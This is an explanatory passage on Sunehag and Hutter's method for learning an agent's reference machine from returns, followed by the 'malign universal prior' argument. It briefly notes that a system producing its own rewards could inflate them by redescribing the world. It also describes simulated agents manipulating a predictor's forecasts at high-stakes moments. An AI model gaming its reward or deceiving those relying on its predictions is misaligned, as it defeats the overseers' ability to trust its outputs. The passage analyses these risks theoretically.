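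Sampling makes recovery much less certain. At odds of 1,024 to 1 against B, a sample of 100 programs contains B in only about one round in eleven. In the other rounds, the update has no evidence for shortening B, so B may become even longer. The proof that returns improve doesn't rule this out, because it applies to exact sums rather than sampled ones. Sunehag and Hutter say that exploration is important when sampling programs, but not how much is needed. Adding programs from other sources would help if they included B.

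The paper compares its method with matching, a pattern in animal behaviour in which the frequency of each action is proportional to its reward. Matching would choose A a third of the time forever, earning about 0.67 on average instead of 0.8, but it would detect an improvement in A. The paper suggests that matching may be so common in nature because natural environments are uncertain and changeable.

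The method also assumes that every program starts from the same situation, as in a computer game that one can restart, so exploration does no lasting damage. Without restarts, a policy that broke something would spoil the test for all later policies, and the update could not undo the damage.

### Mixing what is likely with what is desirable

A good machine for an agent should also describe its environment briefly. Sunehag and Hutter therefore extend the method to pairs (p, q) of a policy p and a program q for an environment. The new machine should give a short joint description to pairs that are both likely and rewarding, which they describe as a way of representing plausibility and desirability together.

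Suppose two environments are equally likely, but a policy earns 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. One update makes the policy's pairing with the better environment nine times as probable as its pairing with the other, and a second update makes it 81 times as probable. Reading these numbers as a forecast would be wishful thinking. Sunehag and Hutter avoid this at first by using a separate, fixed machine to set the probabilities of environments.

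The next version replaces the fixed machine with the real world. The agent runs each policy, observes the data and the return, and updates its reference machine from the results, so the world determines how often each outcome occurs. Here the update compares only the lengths of the agent's programs. Those programs may also print predicted observations, and the actual observations replace any that are wrong. The machine can thus come to encode knowledge of the environment, because programs with that knowledge tend to get higher returns.

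In a final version, only the measure of return stays fixed, and the agent and its environment form one system. Sunehag and Hutter say that this makes sense if the return comes from outside the system, as when a music school sells its students' songs. If the system produced its own rewards, it could raise them by changing how it describes the world. The paper proposes these versions without experiments, so how well any of them would work is unknown.

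### Agents inside the programs

A 2016 blog post by Paul Christiano, discussed in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, raised a different worry about acting on a universal prior. Some of the short programs in the prior may simulate whole universes. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose simple rules produce complicated behaviour. Such universes could contain agents with their own goals. If these agents worked out that someone elsewhere was making decisions with a universal prior, they could arrange for their universe to output that person's data so far, followed by a continuation that served those goals.

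How much influence they would have depends on U. Suppose the true source of the data takes 500 bits to describe on U, while the simulated universe, including instructions for where to read its output, takes 480. The simulated universe then has about a million times the weight. On a machine with enough built-in information to describe the true source in 400 bits, with the simulated universe still at 480, the true source would have 2^80 times the weight. Nobody knows the real lengths, and a universal machine can't give such programs zero weight.

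The limits on total loss still apply, so these agents could cause only a limited number of bad forecasts, but they could save them for when the stakes were highest. The argument is disputed. It also concerns the exact prior, whereas a Levin search would probably run out of time long before a simulated universe produced any agents.
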